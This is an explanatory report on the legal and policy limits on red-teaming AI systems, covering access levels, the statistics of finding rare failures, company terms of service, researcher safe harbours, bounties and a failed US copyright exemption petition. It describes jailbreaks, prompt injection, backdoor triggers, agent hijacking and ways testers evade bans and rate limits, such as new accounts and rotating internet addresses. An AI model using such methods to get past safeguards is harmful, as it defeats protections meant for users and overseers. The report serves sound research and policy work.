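# Legal and policy limits on red-teaming AI systems

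## What red-teaming is and how access rules affect what it finds

Red-teaming an AI system means deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm, in order to find flaws before others exploit them. A tester might disguise a request for bomb-making instructions in many ways, plant commands in a web page that an AI assistant will read, or train a copy of a model further to learn what dangerous knowledge it has. Much of this looks like misuse from the outside. It can breach the contract that users accept and produce material that is illegal to possess. Some of it also requires a model without its safeguards, namely its trained refusals and the classifiers that screen inputs and outputs for harmful content. Companies and governments therefore restrict who may red-team, on which models and under what conditions.

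*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name "red-teaming" to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. American military simulations kept the colours during the Cold War, and the practice spread to computer security and then to AI. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, defined AI red-teaming as a "structured testing effort" to find weak points in an AI system. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) reproduces this definition. The order added that such testing often takes place in a controlled environment and together with the developer, so the definition does not exclude testers who have no agreement with the developer.

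### Benchmarks, audits and security tests

A benchmark runs a fixed list of prompts through a model and produces a score, while a red-teamer decides what to try next based on what the model did. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes one use of red-teaming as an "existence proof", since a single bad output establishes that the behaviour is possible. Red-teaming has become more like benchmarking as testers automate their attacks and publish success rates, which can be very misleading. In one published comparison criticised in the paper, a new attack scored 89% and an older one scored 31%, but the new attack had 392 responses per request in which to succeed and the older attack had only one.

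An audit checks a system or a company against stated criteria. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) applies auditing to developers' safety and security practices. To assess these, an auditor may need access to logs, source code and internal documents as well as the model. Red-teaming can supply evidence for an audit, but a successful attack does not by itself show whether a company met a standard.

AI red-teaming most closely resembles ordinary security testing, in which a hired team imitates a realistic attacker under written rules of engagement, which set what it may touch, and reports its findings through an established disclosure process. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, argue that AI red-teaming should be treated as part of this practice. They compared 99 papers on AI red-teaming with 69 on security red-teaming and found that the AI papers did not report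 a pre-engagement stage, when a security team would normally agree its terms with the system's owner. Opponents hold that AI is fundamentally different from other software and needs its own disclosure centres and bounty rules. Both sides have to deal with the fact that many well-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix, while a programmer can often repair a conventional bug with a small code change. A published attack on an AI model may therefore stay usable for a long time.

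Majumdar and colleagues propose a broader form of red-teaming, in which red teams question a project at seven stages, from the first idea to retirement, beginning with whether the problem needs AI at all. Legal limits mainly affect the narrower activity of attacking a working model, because questioning a design in a meeting rarely breaks a contract or a law.

### Who tests, and when

The developer's own staff can start testing during training, using checkpoints (saved versions of the unfinished model). Hired experts usually join before release. OpenAI has used outside testers since its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, and some developers contract the work to specialist firms. *Organization Matters* (2025) includes interviews with employees of such firms. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute also test before release, by agreement with the developer. Independent researchers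 mostly start after release and test the same product the public uses.

Outside evaluators who get early access have little time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that those who examined Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 had about a week. The European Union's code of practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. In one to three weeks, testers can find obvious weaknesses with existing tools, but they usually cannot design new tests or re-run the ones that broke.

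*Reality Check* (2025) argues for public red-teaming because people without training in attacks may find failures that experts do not anticipate, for instance across languages and cultures. In 2023 the leading US developers promised the White House that they would conduct internal and external red-teaming and offer bounties to outsiders who report flaws. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, point out that nobody set up a mechanism to monitor whether the companies kept these promises.

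### Levels of access

Most outsiders test through a public account, typing requests into the product and reading the replies. This is the right place to look for jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent, because a jailbreak that works here works against the product as sold. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) similarly defends such black-box testing, in which testers see only inputs and outputs, as the minimum for any audit because its results reflect how the system behaves in practice. When a model refuses a request, however, it is hard to tell whether it lacks the knowledge or has it but was stopped by a safeguard. Charnock and colleagues add that rate limits can keep testers from collecting enough responses for a statistically sound result.

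A programming interface (API) lets the tester's own software send requests. The safeguards may be no different, but the tester can send many more requests. A program can repeat one request a thousand times, or vary the wording, keep the version that came closest to getting the model to comply, and vary that again. It can also try an attack developed on a different model with open internals. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) lists both automated search and transferred attacks among the techniques that need only queries. API access therefore adds rare failures and machine-generated jailbreaks to what testers can find.

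Developers can give testers a model with reduced safeguards, either by supplying a "helpful-only" version, which was never trained to refuse, or by switching off the classifiers. Testers use this access for elicitation, which means drawing out the most a model can do to avoid underestimating its dangerous abilities. They can also estimate how much protection the classifiers provide by running the same requests with them on and then off. But testers who have only the unguarded model can't find jailbreaks, because it has no safeguards to bypass, so this access can't replace testing the public product.

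Sources label access to helpful-only models differently. Charnock and colleagues count it as black-box access, because the tester still sees only inputs and outputs. *Frontier AI Auditing* classifies it as "outside-the-box" access, along with access to training data and source code. If a developer reports that an outside evaluator had "black-box access", the evaluator could therefore have had a public account or a model with every filter off.

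White-box access gives testers the model's weights (the numbers that hold what it learned), its activations (the internal values it computes while handling a request) and its gradients, which indicate how a small change would shift the output. Testers can retrain the model to bring out dormant abilities, or alter its internal state directly. They can also look for a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave only when a particular input appears. Casper and colleagues explain that queries alone are unreliable for finding backdoors because there are too many possible inputs to try, so evaluators must guess which ones matter, and a good backdoor uses a trigger that nobody would guess. Grey-box access covers the range between black-box and white-box, where testers see some internal information, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word.

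Developers have reasons to withhold these levels of access. Charnock and colleagues note that output probabilities can help an outsider reconstruct a model's architecture, that attackers could learn from leaked test results where the classifiers are weak, and that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model for a real cyberattack. They think these risks can be managed, for instance through an interface that runs the tester's analysis on the developer's servers so that the weights never leave. This seems right for theft of the weights, but such an interface does less to stop an evaluator from misusing the model's answers, which vetting and contracts can help prevent.

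### The arithmetic of discovery

Suppose an attack succeeds with probability p on each attempt. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

For p = 0.1%, the chance of seeing the flaw at least once is about 10% after 100 attempts, 63% after 1,000 and 95% after 3,000. The table repeats the calculation for a more common flaw and a rarer one, and its last column reverses the reasoning.

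| Attempts | Chance of finding a 1% flaw | Chance of finding a 0.1% flaw | Chance of finding a 0.01% flaw | Highest rate still plausible after no successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% | 3% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 10% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | 95% | 26% | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 95% | 0.01% |

The last column gives the success rate p that would leave only a 5% chance of seeing no successes in n attempts. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p of roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Zero successes in n attempts therefore rules out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/n. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces such bounds to statistical papers of 1934 and 1983.

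*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from the research arm of a security vendor, applies the bound to public test sets. A perfect result on AdvBench, a widely used list of 520 harmful prompts, is consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.57%. For the largest of the study's eight suites, which has 2,100 prompts, the limit is 0.14%. Deployed models handle billions of queries a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). A model with a 0.14% failure rate would fail 1.4 million times in every billion requests of the kind tested.

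### Why it matters who makes the attempts

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, but real attempts are linked. Kaur counts a hundred probes as one trial when an expert shapes each by the last reply. Prompts in a list are also linked, because compilers write many variations on a few templates. If each template has 25 variants and results within a template correlate only weakly (at 0.1), the 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%.

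Attempts also differ enormously in quality. Give each query its own probability and the chance of at least one success becomes

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ),

which a few large values can dominate. Jones and colleagues found that the risk often sits in the queries most likely to work. An experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues on Meta's Llama 2, an old model by now, illustrates the effect. They sent 100 harmful prompts 49 times each while varying how randomly the model chose its words. The average success rate on a single try stayed near 20% at most settings. The share of prompts that worked at least once in 49 tries rose with the randomness, because more prompts moved off a success rate of practically zero. Repeating a hopeless prompt finds nothing, whatever the average may be.

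The same holds for people. In a hypothetical case, one tester in a hundred knows a method that works 10% of the time, and the other ninety-nine have no chance of success. The average success rate per attempt is again 0.1%. If one tester picked at random makes 3,000 attempts, the chance of a discovery is 1%, compared with 95% in the table. If 300 such testers make ten attempts each, the chance rises to about 86%. A rule that halves everyone's attempts lowers that to about 71%, while a rule that excludes the few who know the method lowers it to zero.

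Kaur reaches a similar conclusion using a hypothetical expert campaign that would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. If the campaign doesn't break the model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A fixed prompt list would need about 4,400 clean results to shift the odds ninefold from a failure rate of 0.1% toward one of 0.05%. The 90% and 10% are illustrative, and hardly any developer publishes the real values for its own red teams, so the comparison shows how much skill could matter but doesn't measure its effect in practice.

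Testers can sometimes make up for a lack of skill by making many attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2, without a jailbreak, and repeated each 50 times. Of these requests, 83% succeeded at least once, close to the 88% that an earlier study reported for its best jailbreak. They note that many of the requests were hardly harmful, which inflates both numbers. Better access can also reduce the number of attempts needed. Jones and colleagues read the probability of a harmful answer directly from the model instead of waiting for one to appear, and used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000. For misuse, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The tests used Claude models from 2024, and the method assumes that the test queries resemble later ones.

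A rule about who may test can make that assumption false. The 3/n bound covers only the kinds of attempts that testers made. If weapons scientists may not question a model about weapons, even a million clean results from other testers set no upper limit on what a weapons scientist could get from it.

### Where the limits come from

Six sources of restriction recur, and they act on different parts of this arithmetic.

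- Contract: terms of service forbid many of the requests that a red-teamer needs to send, and a company can suspend the account of a tester who sends them.
- Computer-crime law: statutes against unauthorised access can expose a tester to prosecution or a lawsuit, which deters people who have no agreement with the developer.
- Bans on certain content: where the law prohibits making or possessing an image, as most countries do with child sexual abuse material (CSAM), a successful test can itself be the offence.
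- Secrecy law: people who know which answers about nuclear weapons are correct may not be free to put that knowledge into a test or to publish the result.
- Export control: US law can treat giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export even inside the United States (a "deemed export"), so a tester's nationality can decide the matter.
- The developer's own policy: a company chooses who receives a model with safeguards reduced, and it can halt its own testing, as happened in 2026 after tests reached real systems.

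## Company terms of service and the call for a researcher safe harbour

An independent researcher who opens an account with an AI company accepts the same terms of service as any other user, including a usage policy that lists forbidden uses.

### What the companies forbid

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version effective from 20 November 2026, prohibit "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards". OpenAI defines neither term and lists both alongside terrorism and weapons development. Elsewhere, in a passage on training rival models, it permits "model evaluation and benchmarking". Testing a model on chemistry exams is therefore probably allowed, while coaxing it past a refusal probably isn't. Running AdvBench, a list of harmful prompts, could count as either permitted benchmarking or prohibited safety testing.

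OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover ChatGPT and its other consumer products, also forbid users to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations" or to extract output programmatically. Testers who automate their attacks usually work through the API, which is covered by a separate business agreement. A 2025 copy of OpenAI's business agreement contains the same ban on bypassing mitigations.

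Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is more specific about technique. It bars users from getting around guardrails by instructing the model to produce harmful outputs, for example by "jailbreaking or prompt injection", without Anthropic's prior authorisation. (Prompt injection means planting instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page.) *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, an entry on the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, gives the policy's effective date as 12 November 2026. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) covers similar ground, and Google looks for "attempts to circumvent safety protections" as one sign of misuse.

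All three companies can make exceptions. Google may do so for "educational, documentary, scientific, or artistic considerations". OpenAI can exempt specific partners after reviewing the proposed use and its safeguards, and each exemption covers only that partner and use. None of these exceptions gives researchers a right to test. Researchers can't be sure beforehand that Google's exception will apply to them, and with OpenAI and Anthropic they must ask permission from the company whose product they may end up criticising.

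Researchers who compare several models have to comply with several contracts at once. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Muir, Burnat and Joinson, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of November 2025. It found that the restrictions varied substantially in strictness and specificity, with particular complications for security research, computational social science and psychology.

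Companies use these blanket bans because a request for a nerve-agent recipe looks the same to them whether a doctoral student or a terrorist typed it. A ban lets them cut off both users without first working out who sent the request.

### From a forbidden prompt to a closed account

Suppose a researcher suspects that a chatbot will explain how to make a nerve agent if she asks in a language that its safety training barely covered. Outside testers have found such weaknesses before. She has to send the request to find out, and if it works, she has broken the company's ban on getting around safeguards and arguably its ban on weapons-related use too.

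Automated systems screen what a researcher sends, and Google adds human review. Anthropic's real-time safeguards may block the answer, although the company notes that a block does not by itself indicate a violation. A block still makes the researcher's result harder to interpret. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that outsiders have trouble telling whether a filter caught the request, the model itself declined, or the user interface cut off the reply.

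If Anthropic suspects a breach, it may warn the user or throttle, limit, suspend or end her access. Throttling reduces the number of attempts she can make. If she finds no failures in 3,000 attempts, the highest failure rate still consistent with that result is 0.1%, but it rises to 1% if throttling limits her to 300. OpenAI's consumer terms allow the company to delete the account if it determines that the user broke the rules. She can appeal, and OpenAI decides the appeal.

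A researcher whose account is banned can lose much more than one experiment. Conversations she did not save elsewhere may disappear, her other projects that depend on the same model stop, and OpenAI refunds payments only where the law requires it. Anthropic forbids users to evade a ban by opening a new account. Longpre and colleagues also describe blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses, and suspensions without refunds, with losses that quickly reached hundreds of dollars.

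The company could also take legal action. OpenAI's consumer terms require private arbitration for most disputes but allow requests for court orders to stop "unauthorized use or abuse". An organisation that uses the service, such as a university, must cover OpenAI's costs if a breach of the terms leads to a third-party claim. Researchers may also be liable under anti-hacking statutes. When OpenAI asked a court to dismiss the New York Times's lawsuit against it, it alleged that the newspaper's research into the model amounted to hacking.

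### The 2024 proposal

Longpre and colleagues, a group with expertise in red-teaming, privacy, security and law, had run into these problems in their own work. In early 2024 they compared seven developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. They checked whether each offered

- a public API, any access deeper than final outputs, and a researcher access programme;
- a bounty for security bugs and a legal safe harbour;
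- an account of how it enforces its policy, reasons for its enforcement actions, and a way to appeal.

Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement, and the group found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Several companies had safe harbours, but these mostly covered traditional security problems such as unauthorised access to accounts. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, which makes the protection much weaker because the company that might sue also decides whether it applies.

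The group knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, most of them at Midjourney. They withheld most of the details to protect the people involved, so outsiders can't check how many suspensions there were or what provoked them. They did describe the case of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, who reported with Gary Marcus that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. It also changed its terms to threaten people who do such research with suspension or legal action. The terms include this warning to users who knowingly infringe copyright and cost the company money: "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

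According to Longpre and colleagues, the rules lead many researchers to wait until someone else has tried a kind of test without being punished. Some choose milder attacks, for instance on text rather than on images, or share their findings only with close contacts. In a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre added that people also worry about their chances of a job at the companies they test. Much of the research has focused on Meta's Llama models, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can attack them on their own computer without risking the loss of an account. That work is useful, but it can't show whether a closed product's filters work.

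This evidence comes from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues. The authors acknowledge that it leaves out everyone whom the terms deterred completely, so it can't show how many studies people abandoned. The same paper also contains evidence that the deterrent is weak. It cites a long series of published attacks on commercial models and describes OpenAI's enforcement as often lax. The terms clearly did not stop the field, but they plausibly changed who tests and what they try. Losing a few people with an unusual method can matter more than losing half of all attempts, as the arithmetic of discovery showed. Criminals have little reason to respect a contract, so any deterrence falls mainly on the people who would have reported the flaw.

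The group asked companies for two voluntary commitments. In a legal safe harbour, the company promises not to sue researchers who follow its vulnerability disclosure policy, which sets rules for testing and for reporting flaws. It treats their testing as authorised access and waives any terms that would forbid it. The company can still close a researcher's account, so the group also proposed a technical safe harbour, in which the company makes all reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research. It also reviews research proposals through an independent and timely process, hears appeals openly, reinstates anyone it wrongly suspended, and promises not to restrict research merely because the results may hurt its interests.

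Both commitments would cover every kind of output the usage policy forbids. In return, researchers would stay within the systems the company has opened to testing, leave other people's data alone, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Neither commitment would protect anyone from criminal charges.

### What changed after the open letter

In March 2024 the group published an open letter calling for a safe harbour, which over 350 researchers and advocates signed. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre then took the case to policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024), noting that Congress encouraged companies to protect security research but that AI safety research did not yet have the same support. In February 2025 a Stanford HAI policy brief by the same group, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, reported that no major developer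 offered comprehensive protection and that researchers were not allowed, for example, to jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini even to assess threats to US national security.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes ways to handle flaws once someone has found them: standardised flaw reports, disclosure programmes with a broad scope and a legal safe harbour, and shared infrastructure for passing reports on to everyone affected. Software security has had much of this for years. AI needs the shared infrastructure because the same jailbreak often works on several companies' models, so a researcher who reports it to only one developer leaves the others exposed.

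Individual companies made small changes. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft of the 2024 paper. In a July 2024 copy of its bounty rules, OpenAI promises safe harbour for research on "model issues" that follows those rules, and adds that it might reward academic safety research in very limited cases. It is unclear how this fits with the ban on unsolicited safety testing in the 2026 usage policy, though testing under the disclosure rules may count as solicited. Researchers whose other projects depend on their accounts would want OpenAI to confirm this in writing.

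Google added its exception for scientific and other purposes after the 2024 paper was published. In *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google announced language allowing exceptions for some academic and journalistic uses, but said the update did not change how it enforced its policies. Longpre and colleagues noted that Anthropic's 2023 rules disallowed "adversarial testing". Anthropic's current policy leaves open the possibility of authorised jailbreaking and lists the penalties for breaches, but does not explain how an independent researcher would get authorisation.

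### HackerOne's safe harbour

HackerOne runs a platform where companies invite outsiders to look for flaws in their systems. Since 2022 it has offered them a standard text, the Gold Standard Safe Harbor, that protects conventional security research. HackerOne (2026) announced an AI counterpart, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, in January 2026. HackerOne's user guide, *Safe Harbor*, explains that the AI version covers probing a model's behaviour, unintended outputs, safety bypasses and robustness problems, and lists *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* among the recommendations it follows. The table compares its terms with those of the 2024 proposal.

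| Question | Longpre and colleagues' proposal | HackerOne's safe harbour |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection? | Good-faith researchers who follow the disclosure policy | Researchers who test AI systems in good faith |
| Will the company sue? | No | No |
| Do the terms of service still apply? | Waived for research under the policy | Limited exemptions |
| What if someone else sues? | The company makes known that the research was in good faith | The company supports the researcher |
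| Can the company close the account? | It makes reasonable efforts not to, and reinstates wrongly penalised researchers | The announcement contains no specific promise |
| Who judges good faith? | Not the company alone | Both sides try to agree, then look to best practice |
| Which systems? | Those the developer puts in scope | AI systems the adopter owns or controls, within its existing scope |

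HackerOne's guide answers the complaint about sole discretion by saying the company should not decide unilaterally. It also advises that protection should start when the research does, before the researcher accepts any terms for submitting a report, and that a company may not withdraw it retroactively. But the guide names no arbiter, so if the two sides still disagree after looking at best practice, the researcher might have to persuade a court.

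The limit to systems that the adopter owns or controls matters because many companies build products on someone else's model. For example, a bank that adopts the safe harbour for a customer assistant running on Claude could promise not to sue a researcher who jailbreaks the assistant. But Anthropic's usage policy also applies to the end users of products that integrate Claude, and the bank can't give the authorisation that Anthropic requires. Adopting the safe harbour also doesn't widen a programme's scope, so a company can display the badge and still list only its website as open to testing.

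The effect of HackerOne's framework on research depends on whether the developers of the underlying models adopt it, and there is no public sign that the largest ones have. HackerOne's announcement listed Anthropic among its customers but named no company as an adopter. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*, OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to a request for comment. OpenAI runs its bounties on Bugcrowd, a different platform. HackerOne's older safe harbour is also less common than the company's phrase "widely adopted" suggests. pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), a self-published count from May, found it on 29% of the 590 programmes visible to a logged-in researcher. Some of the other programmes may promise similar protection in their own words.

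### Bounties and vetted access

Researchers who don't want to rely on an exception can look for a programme that invites testing. Bug bounties work well for ordinary software. Infosecurity Magazine reported that OpenAI's security bounty rewarded 409 vulnerabilities between its launch in April 2023 and March 2026. But jailbreaks don't qualify as vulnerabilities under OpenAI's policy on technical security flaws.

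In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a separate Safety Bug Bounty for misuse and safety problems. It accepts reports that an attacker's text can hijack an AI agent (a product that acts on the user's behalf) and make it leak data or do something harmful. It also accepts reports of ways to evade account bans. General jailbreaks are again out of scope. OpenAI may consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and come with "actionable, discrete remediation steps", a condition that excludes weaknesses nobody knows how to fix.

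The hijacking attacks must also work at least half the time. This saves OpenAI's staff from investigating flukes, but it excludes a flaw with a 1% success rate, even though an attacker who can show the same text to a million agents would expect about 10,000 successes. In other respects, the bounty is more permissive than the usage policy. The policy forbids attempts to extract the model's protected reasoning by circumventing safeguards, while the bounty accepts reports of outputs that reveal proprietary information about that reasoning, so a participant has to trust that the bounty's rules take precedence.

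OpenAI periodically runs private campaigns to find jailbreaks that draw out dangerous knowledge, such as those on biological risks in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Researchers must apply to take part. OpenAI also keeps a network of vetted outside red-teamers, who apply to join and are commissioned for specific tasks. CyberScoop reports that some members may work as little as five to ten hours a year. Researchers can apply separately to a programme on safety and misuse. OpenAI chooses the participants in all three, and it also chooses the subject in the network and the private campaigns. This suits a company that wants specific questions about a product answered, but it gives little help to researchers whose main finding is that the company should be investigating different questions.

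Longpre and colleagues had similar doubts about access programmes in 2024. Applicants often heard nothing back, and many believed that knowing an OpenAI employee improved their chances. The silence may not have been due to favouritism, since the companies had few staff to handle the applications.

Conditions on publication can also limit what the public learns. Anthropic's disclosure policy, as CyberScoop describes it, tells researchers to do only the minimum needed to prove a vulnerability exists, and not to reveal it to anyone else without notice from the company. Anthropic adds that it supports their right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing. The minimum-proof rule makes sense for a security hole, where one successful entry proves the hole exists and a second could damage someone's data, but it fits a jailbreak less well because a tester needs many attempts to estimate how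 often it works.

Anthropic also lets eligible users apply for adjusted safeguards through its Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program. A security professional might need this because the standard filters can block legitimate work, such as writing an attack to test an employer's own network. The usage policy allows such work on systems that the user owns or has the owner's permission to test. Verification can make a model more useful for finding flaws in other software, but verified users still need prior authorisation to jailbreak Claude.

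### Would attackers pose as researchers?

The risk that attackers would pose as researchers is a weak objection to a purely legal safe harbour, because protection would depend on what people do rather than who they are. Longpre and colleagues take this argument from a 2022 proposal for research on social media platforms. To keep the protection, an impostor would have to avoid harm, report the flaw promptly and keep it confidential for the agreed period, which would help the company whatever the motive. An impostor who used the model's answer to hurt people would lose the protection and could be sued as before.

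The technical safe harbour is harder to defend, because a company that hesitates to close an account gives an attacker more time. As one solution, Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other trusted bodies vet and register researchers in advance, perhaps through the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US programme that shares computing resources with academics. Each body would have its own API keys, so the developer could trace misuse to that body and hold it responsible. The University of Michigan already acts as this kind of intermediary for researchers who study Meta's social media data.

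This would make impersonation much harder, although a stolen key would still work until someone noticed. It would also narrow the group of testers. A university that is responsible for every misuse will probably be cautious about risky projects and about people it doesn't employ. Southen, an artist investigating a commercial image generator, might never have got a key.

Independent review of suspensions would let anyone test first and explain later. An impostor would gain little if the account stayed closed during the review, because he would have to produce a plausible research record and could only regain the access he had before. The delay would mainly hurt honest researchers, since a two-month review may end after the developer has replaced the model. OpenAI already accepts appeals, so adding an outside reviewer and a deadline would be a modest change. Of the current proposals, this one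 seems to have the best ratio of benefit to risk.

Under all of these arrangements, judging people by their conduct can come too late to prevent harm. A model might give working instructions for a biological weapon to someone who misuses them and only later turns out not to be a researcher. Where the risk is this severe, developers have good grounds to keep their classifiers on for anyone they haven't vetted and to suspend accounts before investigating. But those grounds don't justify suing or permanently banning someone who found and reported a flaw in the classifiers.

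Publication may be a bigger risk than impersonation, because an attacker who can read the paper doesn't need to pose as its author. The usual 90-day confidentiality period does little to reduce this risk if the jailbreak still works when the period ends.

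## US anti-hacking law and the failed petition for an AI research exemption

A company that promises not to sue a researcher gives up only its own claims, and prosecutors can still bring charges. The two US federal laws that worry AI testers most are section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which prohibits bypassing digital locks on copyrighted works, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which prohibits breaking into computers.

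### What section 1201 forbids

Congress passed the DMCA in 1998, when copyright owners feared that people would make perfect copies of digital films and music on a vast scale. Section 1201 forbids people to circumvent a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. The statute defines circumventing as descrambling or decrypting a work, or otherwise avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing the measure, without the copyright owner's authority. A measure "effectively controls access" if people ordinarily need to apply information, a process or a treatment, with the owner's authority, to reach the work. A password prompt is a standard example, because the user has to enter information to get in.

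Bypassing a technical lock on a copyrighted work can be unlawful even when the use of the work is legal. The copyright owner can sue for $200 to $2,500 per act of circumvention, while criminal penalties require a wilful violation for commercial advantage or private financial gain. A tester needs 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of finding a flaw that appears in 0.1% of attempts. If a court counted each jailbreak prompt as a separate act, the minimum damages for those attempts would be $600,000.

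Congress also allowed the Librarian of Congress to grant temporary exemptions every three years for certain uses of certain kinds of work, on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. According to the final rule in the Federal Register (2024), supporters of an exemption must prove that the ban will more likely than not hinder lawful uses over the next three years. The Librarian granted two exemptions in the first round in 2000. In the ninth round, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) recommended more than two dozen.

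One of these covers good-faith security research on computer programs. The researcher must work on a lawfully acquired device, or on a computer whose owner or operator has given permission, and must take care to avoid harm. The results must be used mainly to improve security or safety, and must not help anyone infringe copyright. These conditions suit someone who buys a router and takes its software apart, but they fit chatbot testing poorly, because a chatbot runs on a company's servers and the company usually hasn't given permission for the test. It also isn't clear that racial bias in a chatbot counts as a security flaw.

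### The 2024 petition

Jonathan Weiss petitioned the Copyright Office to let people circumvent access controls on generative AI models solely to research bias. HackerOne, the policy group OpenPolicy and the Hacking Policy Council, a coalition that campaigns for legal protection of security research, wanted the exemption to cover research on other harmful outputs too, such as sexual imagery and copyright infringement. A group of academics including Longpre and Klyman, who had proposed the company safe harbours, also joined, and the supporters settled on the term "AI trustworthiness research".

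The Hacking Policy Council's *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024) summarises the supporters' final case to the Office. They listed the barriers that researchers bypass: filters that block prompts, classifiers that block answers, limits on the number of requests, and the loss of an account. They accepted that terms of service are not themselves a technological measure. They asked the Office to state explicitly if it thought the other barriers didn't qualify either.

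As evidence of deterrence, they cited the 2024 open letter, which had more than 350 signatories. They also cited *Masterkey* (2024), a jailbreaking study by Gelei Deng and colleagues, who ran only a small experiment on Baidu's chatbot Ernie because repeated failed jailbreaks led to suspension. Their best-known individual case was Midjourney's ban of the artist Reid Southen.

The petition's opponents were the software association ACT, the two bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs, and a coalition of creative industries. None of them was an AI developer. They had three main objections.

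- The exemption was too broad. Manufacturers were adding AI to televisions and disc players, so a right to circumvent for AI research might also let people break the copy protection on films.
- The supporters had not identified any protective measure that section 1201 covers, or explained how researchers would circumvent it. Researchers created password-protected accounts, but nobody proposed to break the passwords. What actually stood in their way was a contract, and the Copyright Office has no power to release anyone from a contract.
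- It was too early. Lawmakers were still working out rules for AI, and opponents thought a copyright proceeding was the wrong place to pre-empt them.

Supporters had more success inside the government. The Justice Department's computer crime section wrote that good-faith research on potentially harmful AI outputs should have an exemption like the one for security research. Senator Mark Warner urged the Office to consider extending the security exemption to safety flaws, including bias. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that the Register must consult, also supported an exemption. In its summary of the proceeding, NTIA listed AI trustworthiness research among the activities that copyright law should not hinder.

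The supporters' draft covered research on a company's computers only "with the authorization of the owner or operator". A researcher who had that authorisation would have little need for an exemption, and one who jailbroke ChatGPT against OpenAI's rules wouldn't qualify, so NTIA also proposed removing the condition.

### Why the Register said no

In October 2024 the Register, Shira Perlmutter, recommended refusing the petition, and the Librarian followed her advice. The supporters had to show that researchers could do this work if it weren't for section 1201. She found that the companies' control of their own platforms was stopping them, because a researcher could still lose her account even with an exemption. She did not doubt that the research was valuable, and she thought that it was probably non-infringing and that all four fair use factors would favour it.

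The supporters' own documents backed this argument. In their letter, they acknowledged that the exemption would not change the terms of service or a company's ability to enforce them. A paper they cited had observed that legal protection alone doesn't prevent account suspensions.

According to the U.S. Copyright Office, the conduct that the supporters described probably did not count as circumvention in any case.

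A login system is an access control, and hacking it could violate section 1201. But researchers who return after a ban by opening a new account or borrowing a colleague's enter valid credentials. Most district courts that have considered the question have held that using valid credentials is not circumvention, even when the user lacks permission to use them.

A rate limit requires users to refrain from sending too many requests, not to apply information to get in. One method that the supporters described, automated backoff, means waiting longer after each error message, and OpenAI's own documentation explains how to do it. Another was to rotate internet addresses. On that method, the Register relied on a 2016 decision in which a court rejected a section 1201 claim over blocks on traffic from certain providers, because the defendants could still reach the site through other providers.

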